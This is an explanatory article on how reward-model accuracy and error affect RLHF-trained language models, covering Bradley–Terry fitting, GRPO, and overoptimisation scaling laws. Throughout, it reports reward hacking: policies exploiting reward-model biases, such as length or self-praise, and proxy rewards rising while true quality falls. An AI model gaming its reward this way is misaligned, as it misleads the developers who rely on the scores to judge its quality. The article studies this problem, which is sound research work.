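# How the quality of a reward model affects the language model trained on it

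## What does a reward model do in training, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of response that score well. Most reward models learn to score from people's judgements, so the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

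Developers use a reward model because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour. A user may want a funny reply, but it is very hard to define "funny" in a form that a computer could maximise. People can still say which of two replies they found funnier. However, a reward model trained on such judgements only estimates quality, and training pushes the language model towards the estimate's mistakes as readily as towards real quality. How much damage a mistake does depends on its kind and on how hard the training pushes, and a little mathematics makes this dependence fairly exact.

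### From comparisons to scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

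Comparisons have practical advantages over marks out of ten. Ranking N responses yields N(N−1)/2 pairs to learn from, where rating them yields only N marks, and Chaudhari and colleagues add that people probably find a relative judgement easier to make and to keep consistent. But a comparison contains no score. To get from one to the other, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choices from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

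P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

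The loss contains only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the loss. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting language model averaged 0 before comparing the reward models. The usual measure of a reward model's quality is ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the same order as the human labels (or some more trusted score). Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, as well as where zero is.

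### From scores to a new policy

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and they call the model as it stood before this training the reference policy. They usually want the policy to score well without straying too far from where it began, so they maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y on prompt x. It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy, π_ref, and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produced. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

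This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when the policy equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective. Lambert gives the same relation solved for the reward, r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z.

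Ideal training therefore reweights the responses, multiplying each one's old probability by a factor exponential in its score. If one response scores β points higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Real runs seldom reach this optimum, and some use no penalty at all. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in nearly all their reinforcement-learning runs, and found that adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The formula is still a good guide to which errors will matter.

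### Two responses and one error

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with true rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The reward model scores the better one correctly and gives the worse one an undeserved bonus b. By the formula, the odds of the worse response against the better one become exp((b − 1)/β). Its probability after ideal training is then:

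| Bonus b to the worse response | β = 0.5 (weaker optimisation) | β = 0.1 (stronger optimisation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 99.3% |

With a bonus of 0.5 the reward model overrates the bad response badly, but it still ranks the pair correctly, and stronger optimisation all but removes the harm. With a bonus of 1.5 the order flips, and the same increase in strength drives the policy almost wholly to the bad response. In that last case the average score rises from 1.25 to about 1.50 while the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.007. (The curves from full-scale experiments, in which true quality first rises and only later falls, need more than two responses.)

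The table also shows that reward models with the same ranking accuracy can produce policies with different error rates. Bonuses of 0 and 0.5 both give a perfect ranking, but at β = 0.5 the resulting policies err 12% and 27% of the time, respectively.

The example assumed for simplicity that both responses start out equally likely, but the result depends on the starting probabilities. If the reference policy produces the bad response only once in 1,000 tries, a bonus of 1.5 raises its probability to 0.3% at β = 0.5, 13% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05. A reversed ranking is harmless while the policy hardly ever produces the bad response. An error is exploitable when the reward model consistently favours bad responses that the policy produces often enough for training to reinforce them.

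### How the training algorithm uses the scores

No one can compute π_opt directly, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. Training approaches it in small steps. In a policy-gradient method, the policy writes some responses, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make response y more probable. The advantage A measures how much better than expected the response turned out. The update makes y more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative. The reward model affects the update only through A.

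Algorithms differ mainly in what they take as "expected". Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard choice, trains a second large network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, introduced, does without that network. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, scores them all, and computes

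A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in response i receives this advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and it applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of in the reward. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient β to 0.04.

The reward does not have to come from a reward model in the narrow sense. In mathematics, it can come from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks the response. *DeepSeekMath* calls this kind of reward a rule, as opposed to a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a judge, which is a language model with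 instructions for grading. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which each prompt has a list of criteria, a judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share met. The score used in training is called the proxy reward, whatever its source.

When a verifier mistakenly passes a wrong response, it rewards that response and also weakens the reward for correct responses in the same group. For example, if two of eight responses are correct and the verifier is accurate, the correct ones each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If the verifier passes one wrong response, that response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while the advantage of each correct response falls from +1.73 to +1.29.

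Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the score differences within a group. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 however close the scores are, so the bonus of 0.5 in the earlier example would not change the update, and the bonus of 1.5 would exactly reverse it. In larger groups, if the responses are about equally good and their scores differ only by error, the division makes those differences as large as real differences in quality would be. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the usefulness of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. If all the rewards are identical, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

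### The ways a reward can be wrong

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) expresses a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and noise. The bias and the noise behave very differently under optimisation.

Noise, or random error, is error that, given a response's true quality, has nothing to do with anything else about the response. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. If a response scores above average, the share of its lead that one should expect to be real is

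Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

When true quality and noise have equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Selecting for high scores therefore still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores. A judge that samples its verdict may grade the same response differently on two occasions, and these errors average out over many updates. Lambert mentions the common trick of setting the judge's sampling temperature to 0 so that its ratings vary less, but consistent ratings can still be wrong.

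Systematic bias is error tied to a feature of the response, such as its length or its flattery of the user. It is more dangerous than random error because the same feature can appear in responses to many prompts. The policy learns nothing general from one answer about tax law that happened to score too high, but if long answers regularly score too high, it learns to write at length about everything. Designers of judges expect such biases, and a well-known judging prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the model to ignore the length of the responses and the order in which they appear. Wang and colleagues created a controlled bias by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as explicit self-praise. Such a bonus can reverse the order of two responses only if their original scores are less than 0.5 apart, so the harm it does depends on how often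 good and bad responses score that close together.

A reward model can become biased toward a feature that nobody preferred. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that learns to favor longer answers because the longer answers in its training pairs were better, and then keeps rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Alternatively, length itself might never have improved the answers, because informativeness made them both longer and better.

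Too little data or too small a reward model is better thought of as a cause of error than as another kind of error. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tried did barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not help, but using four times as much data helped substantially. They also discarded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because these performed near chance even on the full data set.

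The scale of the scores can be wrong even when their order is perfect. The reward appears in the optimum formula only as r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The policy is then optimised twice as hard as its developers intended, even though ranking accuracy is unchanged. Random errors in the labels can compress the scores as well as scatter them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped 25% of their training labels to mimic human annotators, who typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. If a pair's labels are right three times in four, the score gap that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is log 3, or about 1.1, however large the true difference in quality. GRPO cancels a uniform change of scale when it computes advantages, but not one that differs between responses in the same group.

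A reward model can also be wrong about responses unlike those it was trained on. Chaudhari and colleagues define a reward model's coverage as the fraction of all possible prompts and responses for which it has human feedback. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token sequences, so coverage is close to zero. Many scoring functions fit the labelled data perfectly but disagree on other responses, and the data aren't enough to determine which function is right. Training makes this worse by moving the policy towards responses that the annotators never saw. *DeepSeekMath* tried to address this by retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs mixed with 10% of the older data.

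The same kind of error can do different amounts of damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors as harmful, benign or even beneficial by their effect on the policy's progress under policy gradients. The two-response example suggests why this classification is needed, since a bonus of 0.5 is a serious problem at one value of β and a trivial one at another.

### Measuring the error with a gold reward

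Measuring any of this requires knowing the true quality of a response, but human labels are too expensive to collect at every step of many training runs. Gao and colleagues instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and could measure the gold score at any point. Coste and colleagues reproduced this setup with openly available components, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. Their proxies reached 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

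The design lets researchers measure the proxy's error and vary one cause at a time, but it measures only the distance between two models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any gap between the labels and what people really want, for example when annotators pick the response that merely looks right. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. Their gold and proxy models shared an architecture, and where both overrate the same bad response, the experiment records no error. The gold model was also trained on limited data, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts into unfamiliar text, which is where accurate scores matter most to the experiment. Using a single gold score per response also means assuming that there is one correct score. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, a reward model averages over its annotators, and the result may match no actual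 person's preferences.

Newer substitutes change these limits but do not remove them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the training verifier against the unanimous verdict of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), so a blind spot specific to one model family is less of a concern. However, the verifier and the three models all grade against the same rubric, so they all give high scores to a policy that satisfies a badly written one. In mathematics, an exact check of the final answer comes closest to a real gold standard, but it also gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

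## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Replacing a poor reward model with a more accurate one usually leads to a better language model after training. Among reward models that are already fairly good, ranking accuracy is a weak predictor of which will train the best language model by reinforcement learning. It is a much better predictor of results in best-of-N sampling, where a fixed language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one.

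An early study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones. It covered three tasks (relevance, factuality and completeness) on QA-FEEDBACK, a question-answering data set, and used reward models built on Longformer, a 2020 design for reading long documents. If this finding held in general, developers would do well to stop improving their reward models at some point, so the larger comparisons that followed are a useful check on it.

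### Ten reward models with a known share of wrong labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) controlled how much their reward models differed by reversing a different share of the training labels at random for each. They trained all ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each one, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty. They used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

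They measured accuracy on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a widely used test in which a reward model has to score a chosen response above a rejected one. To measure the outcome, they compared training on the proxy with training on the gold reward itself:

(G(policy trained on proxy) − G(starting policy)) / (G(policy trained on gold) − G(starting policy))

Here G is a policy's average gold reward. A value of 1 means training on the proxy worked as well as training on the gold reward would have, and a negative value means it made the policy worse.

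Wen and colleagues found a Spearman rank correlation between proxy accuracy and policy quality of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. They also report Kendall's tau, which converts into the share of comparisons in which the more accurate proxy produced the better policy. Ignoring ties, that share is about 83% for best-of-N and 73% for PPO. They call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh, but they also found that proxies of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

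Purely random error would not allow such differences. In Gao and colleagues' simple case of independent, normally distributed noise, the gap in gold reward and the gap in proxy reward between any two responses have some correlation ρ, and they agree in sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. That probability is the ranking accuracy, a. The square of ρ is the share of a high-scoring response's lead that one should expect to be real, so:

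real share of the lead = cos²(πa)

Under these simple assumptions, the reward model's accuracy would determine how much of the apparent improvement is real. About 10% of the improvement would be real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%.

Wen and colleagues computed the same curve numerically and compared it with their best-of-N results, which differed substantially from the curve for some reward models. With one gold model, stronger selection hardly ever reduced the gold reward, but with another it eventually did so for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The researchers had flipped labels at random, but the reward models trained on those labels evidently did not all make random errors.

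The experiment covers a narrow range of reward models. All ten share a base model and training prompts, and each gold model is only another member of the same family. The reward models that developers choose between also differ in data, size and origin.

### Selection and reinforcement learning compared

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on a much more varied set of 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

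The best-of-N test used 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each of 113 reward models selected one response per prompt, and the selected responses were scored on seven other benchmarks, covering skills including mathematics, code, factual recall and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on the reward model benchmark correlated strongly with the average quality of the responses they selected (Pearson r = 0.87, or about three quarters of the variance). The correlation would probably be lower among the top ten, because the full set included both weak and strong reward models, and such a wide spread raises a correlation.

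Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, using each of 17 reward models in turn, and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1. A version that the institute had trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. Reward models that scored low on the benchmark tended to train worse policies, but those that scored between about 50 and 68.5 did about equally well, and their policies came close to the DPO model's score. Malik and colleagues note that this agrees with *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, in which Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that reward models with different scores on accuracy benchmarks performed similarly well in PPO.

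The policy's results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy (from Llama Instruct, for example, rather than Tulu). Several of these reward models hardly helped, even though they were among the top scorers on the benchmark. Results also dropped, but by less, when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap.

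The mismatch did not harm the best-of-N results, even though those responses came from the same Tulu model, so the mismatched reward models could judge that model's ordinary responses well enough. The problem seems to have arisen during training because PPO moved the policy towards responses it had rarely written before, though the experiment does not isolate this cause.

Malik and colleagues checked other benchmarks against their own runs and found that these also correlated well with best-of-N results but poorly with the results of reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already extended the evaluation of reward models to the policies that RLHF training produces.

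### Judges above and below a threshold

Answer checking should give accuracy a better chance, since a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. In *VerifyBench* (2025), researchers built a test from 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one incorrect response, all checked by human annotators. They also built a harder test of 1,000 responses on which strong language models disagreed. They then used five verifiers to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by GRPO on mathematics problems:

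| Verifier | Accuracy, standard test | Accuracy, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| math-verify (a rule-based program) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 84.3% |

The two strongest judges, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, produced significant gains on three sets of mathematics problems, while weak ones could leave the policy worse than before training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, of these judges, those with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse and those with 92% or more improved it.

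The experiment does not establish 81% as a general limit. The turning point could lie anywhere between 81% and 92%, because no judge fell in that range. More importantly, an 81% judge should not do harm if its errors are random, because its rewards would still favour correct answers on average. The standard test has equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so a judge that is right 81.1% of the time passes correct responses about 62 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. *VerifyBench* attributes the damage to substantial bias in the weaker judges' rewards, which fits this calculation. The judge may also have been much less accurate on the policy's own responses than on the standard test. On the hard test, Qwen3-1.7B was right only about half the time.

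Gupta and Joshi also report a comparison by Plesner and colleagues (2026) in which a stronger verifier led to a higher reward on a coding task. Training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier helped, but levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier.

### A much better checker and a small gain

A more accurate reward model can also bring only a small improvement. *xVerify* (2025) presents a family of language models trained to decide whether a long response reaches the right final answer. In its tests, even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, outperformed every other method except GPT-4o. *VerifyBench* separately measured the 8-billion-parameter version at 92.0% on the standard test, against 67.0% for the program math-verify. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of math-verify as the training reward improved the policy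 by only 0.8 points.

Part of the explanation may be that the accuracy figure averages over different types of answers. Math-verify correctly judges 55.0% of multiple-choice answers and 51.6% of answers in words, but 85.6% of numerical answers. xVerify's lead is 25 points overall but only about 8 on numerical answers, so a policy that trains mostly on problems with numerical answers would benefit only from the smaller difference.

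It also matters whether a reward model's errors are rejections of correct answers or acceptances of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers, and that most of their errors are rejections of correct answers written in an unexpected form. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but they miss 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. A policy can avoid these rejections by learning the expected form, and Gupta and Joshi mention that policies learned to put their answers in the LaTeX "boxed" format that math-verify recognises. As a policy does this, the same checker becomes more accurate on its responses, which leaves fewer errors for a better checker to fix.

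The survey lists other improvements over rule-based checking that produced somewhat larger gains. A small language model that re-examined only the answers a rule had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points. Combining rules with a model-based verifier added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. Better checking helps, but these gains are small compared with the differences in accuracy on a fixed test.

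### A less accurate judge that did better on some tasks

Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison in which a judge scored lower on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. The experiment comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter language model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. The same model then scored each response on every requirement, aided by small programs for requirements that could be tested exactly, such as the number of commas. The researchers used the weighted average of these scores to decide which of two responses was better, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs by DPO. They repeated the procedure with two well-known reward models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM, in place of the checklist judge.

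The table shows part of the results. The first two columns show the scorer's accuracy on two sections of RewardBench. The other columns show the trained policy's scores on two tests of whether it obeys explicit constraints (IFEval and FollowBench) and two tests of general helpfulness (Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval). The helpfulness scores are corrected for style or length.

| Scorer | Chat Hard | Reasoning | IFEval | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
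|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 72.5 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-27B | 89.9 | 98.1 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 97.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklist judge | 80.7 | 88.5 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The policy trained with the checklist followed constraints better, but the one trained with Skywork did better on both measures of general helpfulness. So the survey's phrase "trains better policies" is too broad. Each scorer improved its policy most in the qualities that the scorer was good at recognising, and RewardBench accuracy did not reflect this difference.

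The accuracy figures also come from a weaker version of the judge than the one used in training. In training, the model saw candidate responses of varying quality before writing its checklists, which helped it list ways a response could fail. For the RewardBench test, it wrote them without seeing any responses. When the researchers trained a policy with checklists written directly from the instruction, its FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8. That is still higher than the scores of the policies trained with Skywork or ArmoRM, so the less accurate judge still trained the policy that was better at following constraints in this fairer comparison, but its lead was about half as large.

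Another reason not to generalise from this result is that a judge could do well in this experiment and still be a poor reward for PPO or GRPO. The experiment used DPO on a fixed set of pairs written by the starting model, and the researchers kept only the 40% with the largest differences in score on some requirement. Because the pairs were fixed, the policy could not try new responses during training and learn which mistakes the judge rewarded.

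### Is there an accuracy paradox?

Higher accuracy was associated with better language models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but its benefit levelled off in Malik and colleagues'. None of the larger comparisons found that moderate accuracy is best in general. Several features of such experiments can still cause a more accurate reward model to train a worse language model in a particular comparison.

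The size of the reward model might explain Chen and colleagues' result. They used Longformer models, and the published versions of these have well under a billion parameters, whereas Wen and colleagues used reward models with 8 billion. A small model could achieve high accuracy on a limited set of comparisons by relying on features that separate good responses from bad ones in that set but may no longer do so once the policy changes. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied the size of the reward model and kept the task the same.

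On a narrow task, a reward model can judge an answer's relevance very accurately without measuring its other qualities, and strong training on that score may damage those qualities. A similar trade-off appeared on a broader scale when the policy trained on Skywork's preferences gained 7.5 points on Arena-Hard but lost 4.5 on IFEval. A researcher who ran only one of those tests would have seen only the gain or only the loss.

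The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the policy that researchers evaluate, can reverse a ranking too. The gold reward may rise and later fall during training, so two policies compared after the same number of steps can be at different stages. Using the same KL penalty coefficient, β, for both does not make the comparison fair, because cleaner labels widen the gaps between a reward model's scores. Raising the share of correct labels for a pair from 75% to 90% doubles the score gap that minimises the training loss, and so doubles the strength of optimisation at the same β unless the algorithm rescales the rewards. The policy trained with the more accurate reward model could therefore pass its best point sooner and look worse at the end.

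Malik and colleagues avoided much of this by reporting the best intermediate checkpoint across a range of training settings. Their results show what each reward model can achieve when training stops at the right moment, but they leave out any later decline. Choosing that moment requires a trusted test of quality. A developer who has only the proxy reward may see larger differences between reward models than the plateau in these results suggests.

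Accuracy depends heavily on the test. Math-verify is 25 points less accurate than Qwen3-4B on the standard version of VerifyBench but almost 4 points more accurate on the hard version. The researchers chose the hard items because language models disagreed about them, which puts language-model judges at a disadvantage. Because 709 of the 1,000 hard responses are wrong, a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%, nearly as much as Qwen3-4B. The rankings of reward models can also change between tests. One general reward model scored 93.3% on RewardBench but only 63.5% at telling correct from incorrect responses in VerifyBench without the reference answer, while a specialised model scored 82.1% and 78.0%. A reward model that is highly accurate on one benchmark may be only moderately accurate on the responses that matter for training.

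For this reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports accuracy separately for responses from the starting policy and for responses from an existing data set. It also finds that something like the paradox can in fact occur when a reward model ranks responses well but gives them such similar scores that the policy learns slowly.

### What accuracy predicts

High accuracy is good evidence that a reward model will choose well among responses from a fixed language model, especially when it is tested and used on the same skill. Accuracy on the mathematics section of RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-N results in mathematics and coding particularly well. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on those prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results. They suggest that during PPO, what the policy learns from one domain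 changes its behaviour in another.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence supports rejecting reward models with low accuracy, but not choosing between two good ones because one scores a few points higher.

Choosing the right responses for the accuracy test can make it somewhat more informative. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold reward and varied which ones the reward model had to compare. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared good responses with middling ones, and best-of-N results best when it compared middling responses with poor ones. They think this is because PPO optimises harder and moves the policy into the range of good responses, so the reward model then has to distinguish between those. Taking the test responses from the language model to be optimised made little consistent difference. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from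 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N.

The correlation with PPO results weakened steadily as the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases. Paraphrasing affected the best-of-N correlation less. Having the reward model rank five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for nearly every measure of ranking quality they tried. But once they counted the cost of labelling the extra responses, ranking five had no significant advantage for PPO.

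A developer choosing a reward model for PPO also has to consider how it fits the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend using the training recipe of the top model on their benchmark rather than simply downloading the model. Developers can then apply the recipe in their own setup, so that the reward model and the policy come from the same line of models and learn from similar prompts.

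## How far can a language model be optimised against an imperfect reward model?

Optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model usually improves it at first. Past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured this decline using a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and most later work on the question starts from the curves they fitted.

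### The rise and the fall

They measured the amount of optimisation by the distance d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the starting policy, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With the starting policy's average gold reward set to 0, two formulas described the gold reward R:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

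The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the improvement.

Under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula for gold reward cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

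The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The KL of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N−1)/N, so it can be calculated for any N when extending the curve.

The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy reward was the correct answer, "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

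### What moves the peak

A language model can be optimised further against a larger reward model. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and reward models trained on 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model size. Training on more comparisons also improved gold scores, but the coefficients did not follow a simple formula as the number of comparisons grew.

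A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. But the KL at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold rewards were almost the same for both. This is weak evidence that larger policies are no quicker to exploit a reward model, since it comes from only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it, so a KL budget that suits best-of-N can't be carried over to PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

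They also predicted the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model k times during training. If each new reward model is as good as the last and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by βd log k. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become very short.

At any given KL, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO on an ordinary proxy reward produced a much better policy with the penalty than without. The two findings are compatible, because the later paper compared finished policies, and a run without a penalty may have continued far past the point where its policy was best. Stopping it earlier might have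 worked as well as the penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines reference resets, in which the current policy becomes the new reference policy after each stage of training. In theory, each stage multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where β is the penalty coefficient, so k stages should have the same result as one stage with the weaker penalty β/k. The proxy reward was roughly as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. This result is harder to reconcile with a fixed curve, since two runs trained differently can evidently reach a similar proxy reward and still produce policies of different quality.

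### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose an answer derived from a deliberately simple model.

There is a large pool of possible responses, and each one's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards. The starting policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The optimised policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, as long as its average KL from the starting policy is at most K. Its gain Δ over μ then satisfies

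Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by K and once by M.

For the KL half, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality. For any two distributions P and Q, the average of a function f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. They take P as the optimised policy, Q as the starting policy and f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Because the starting policy chooses blindly, R is an ordinary normal draw under Q, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

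Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This minimum grows with the square root of the KL divergence, the same growth that Gao and colleagues saw before the peak.

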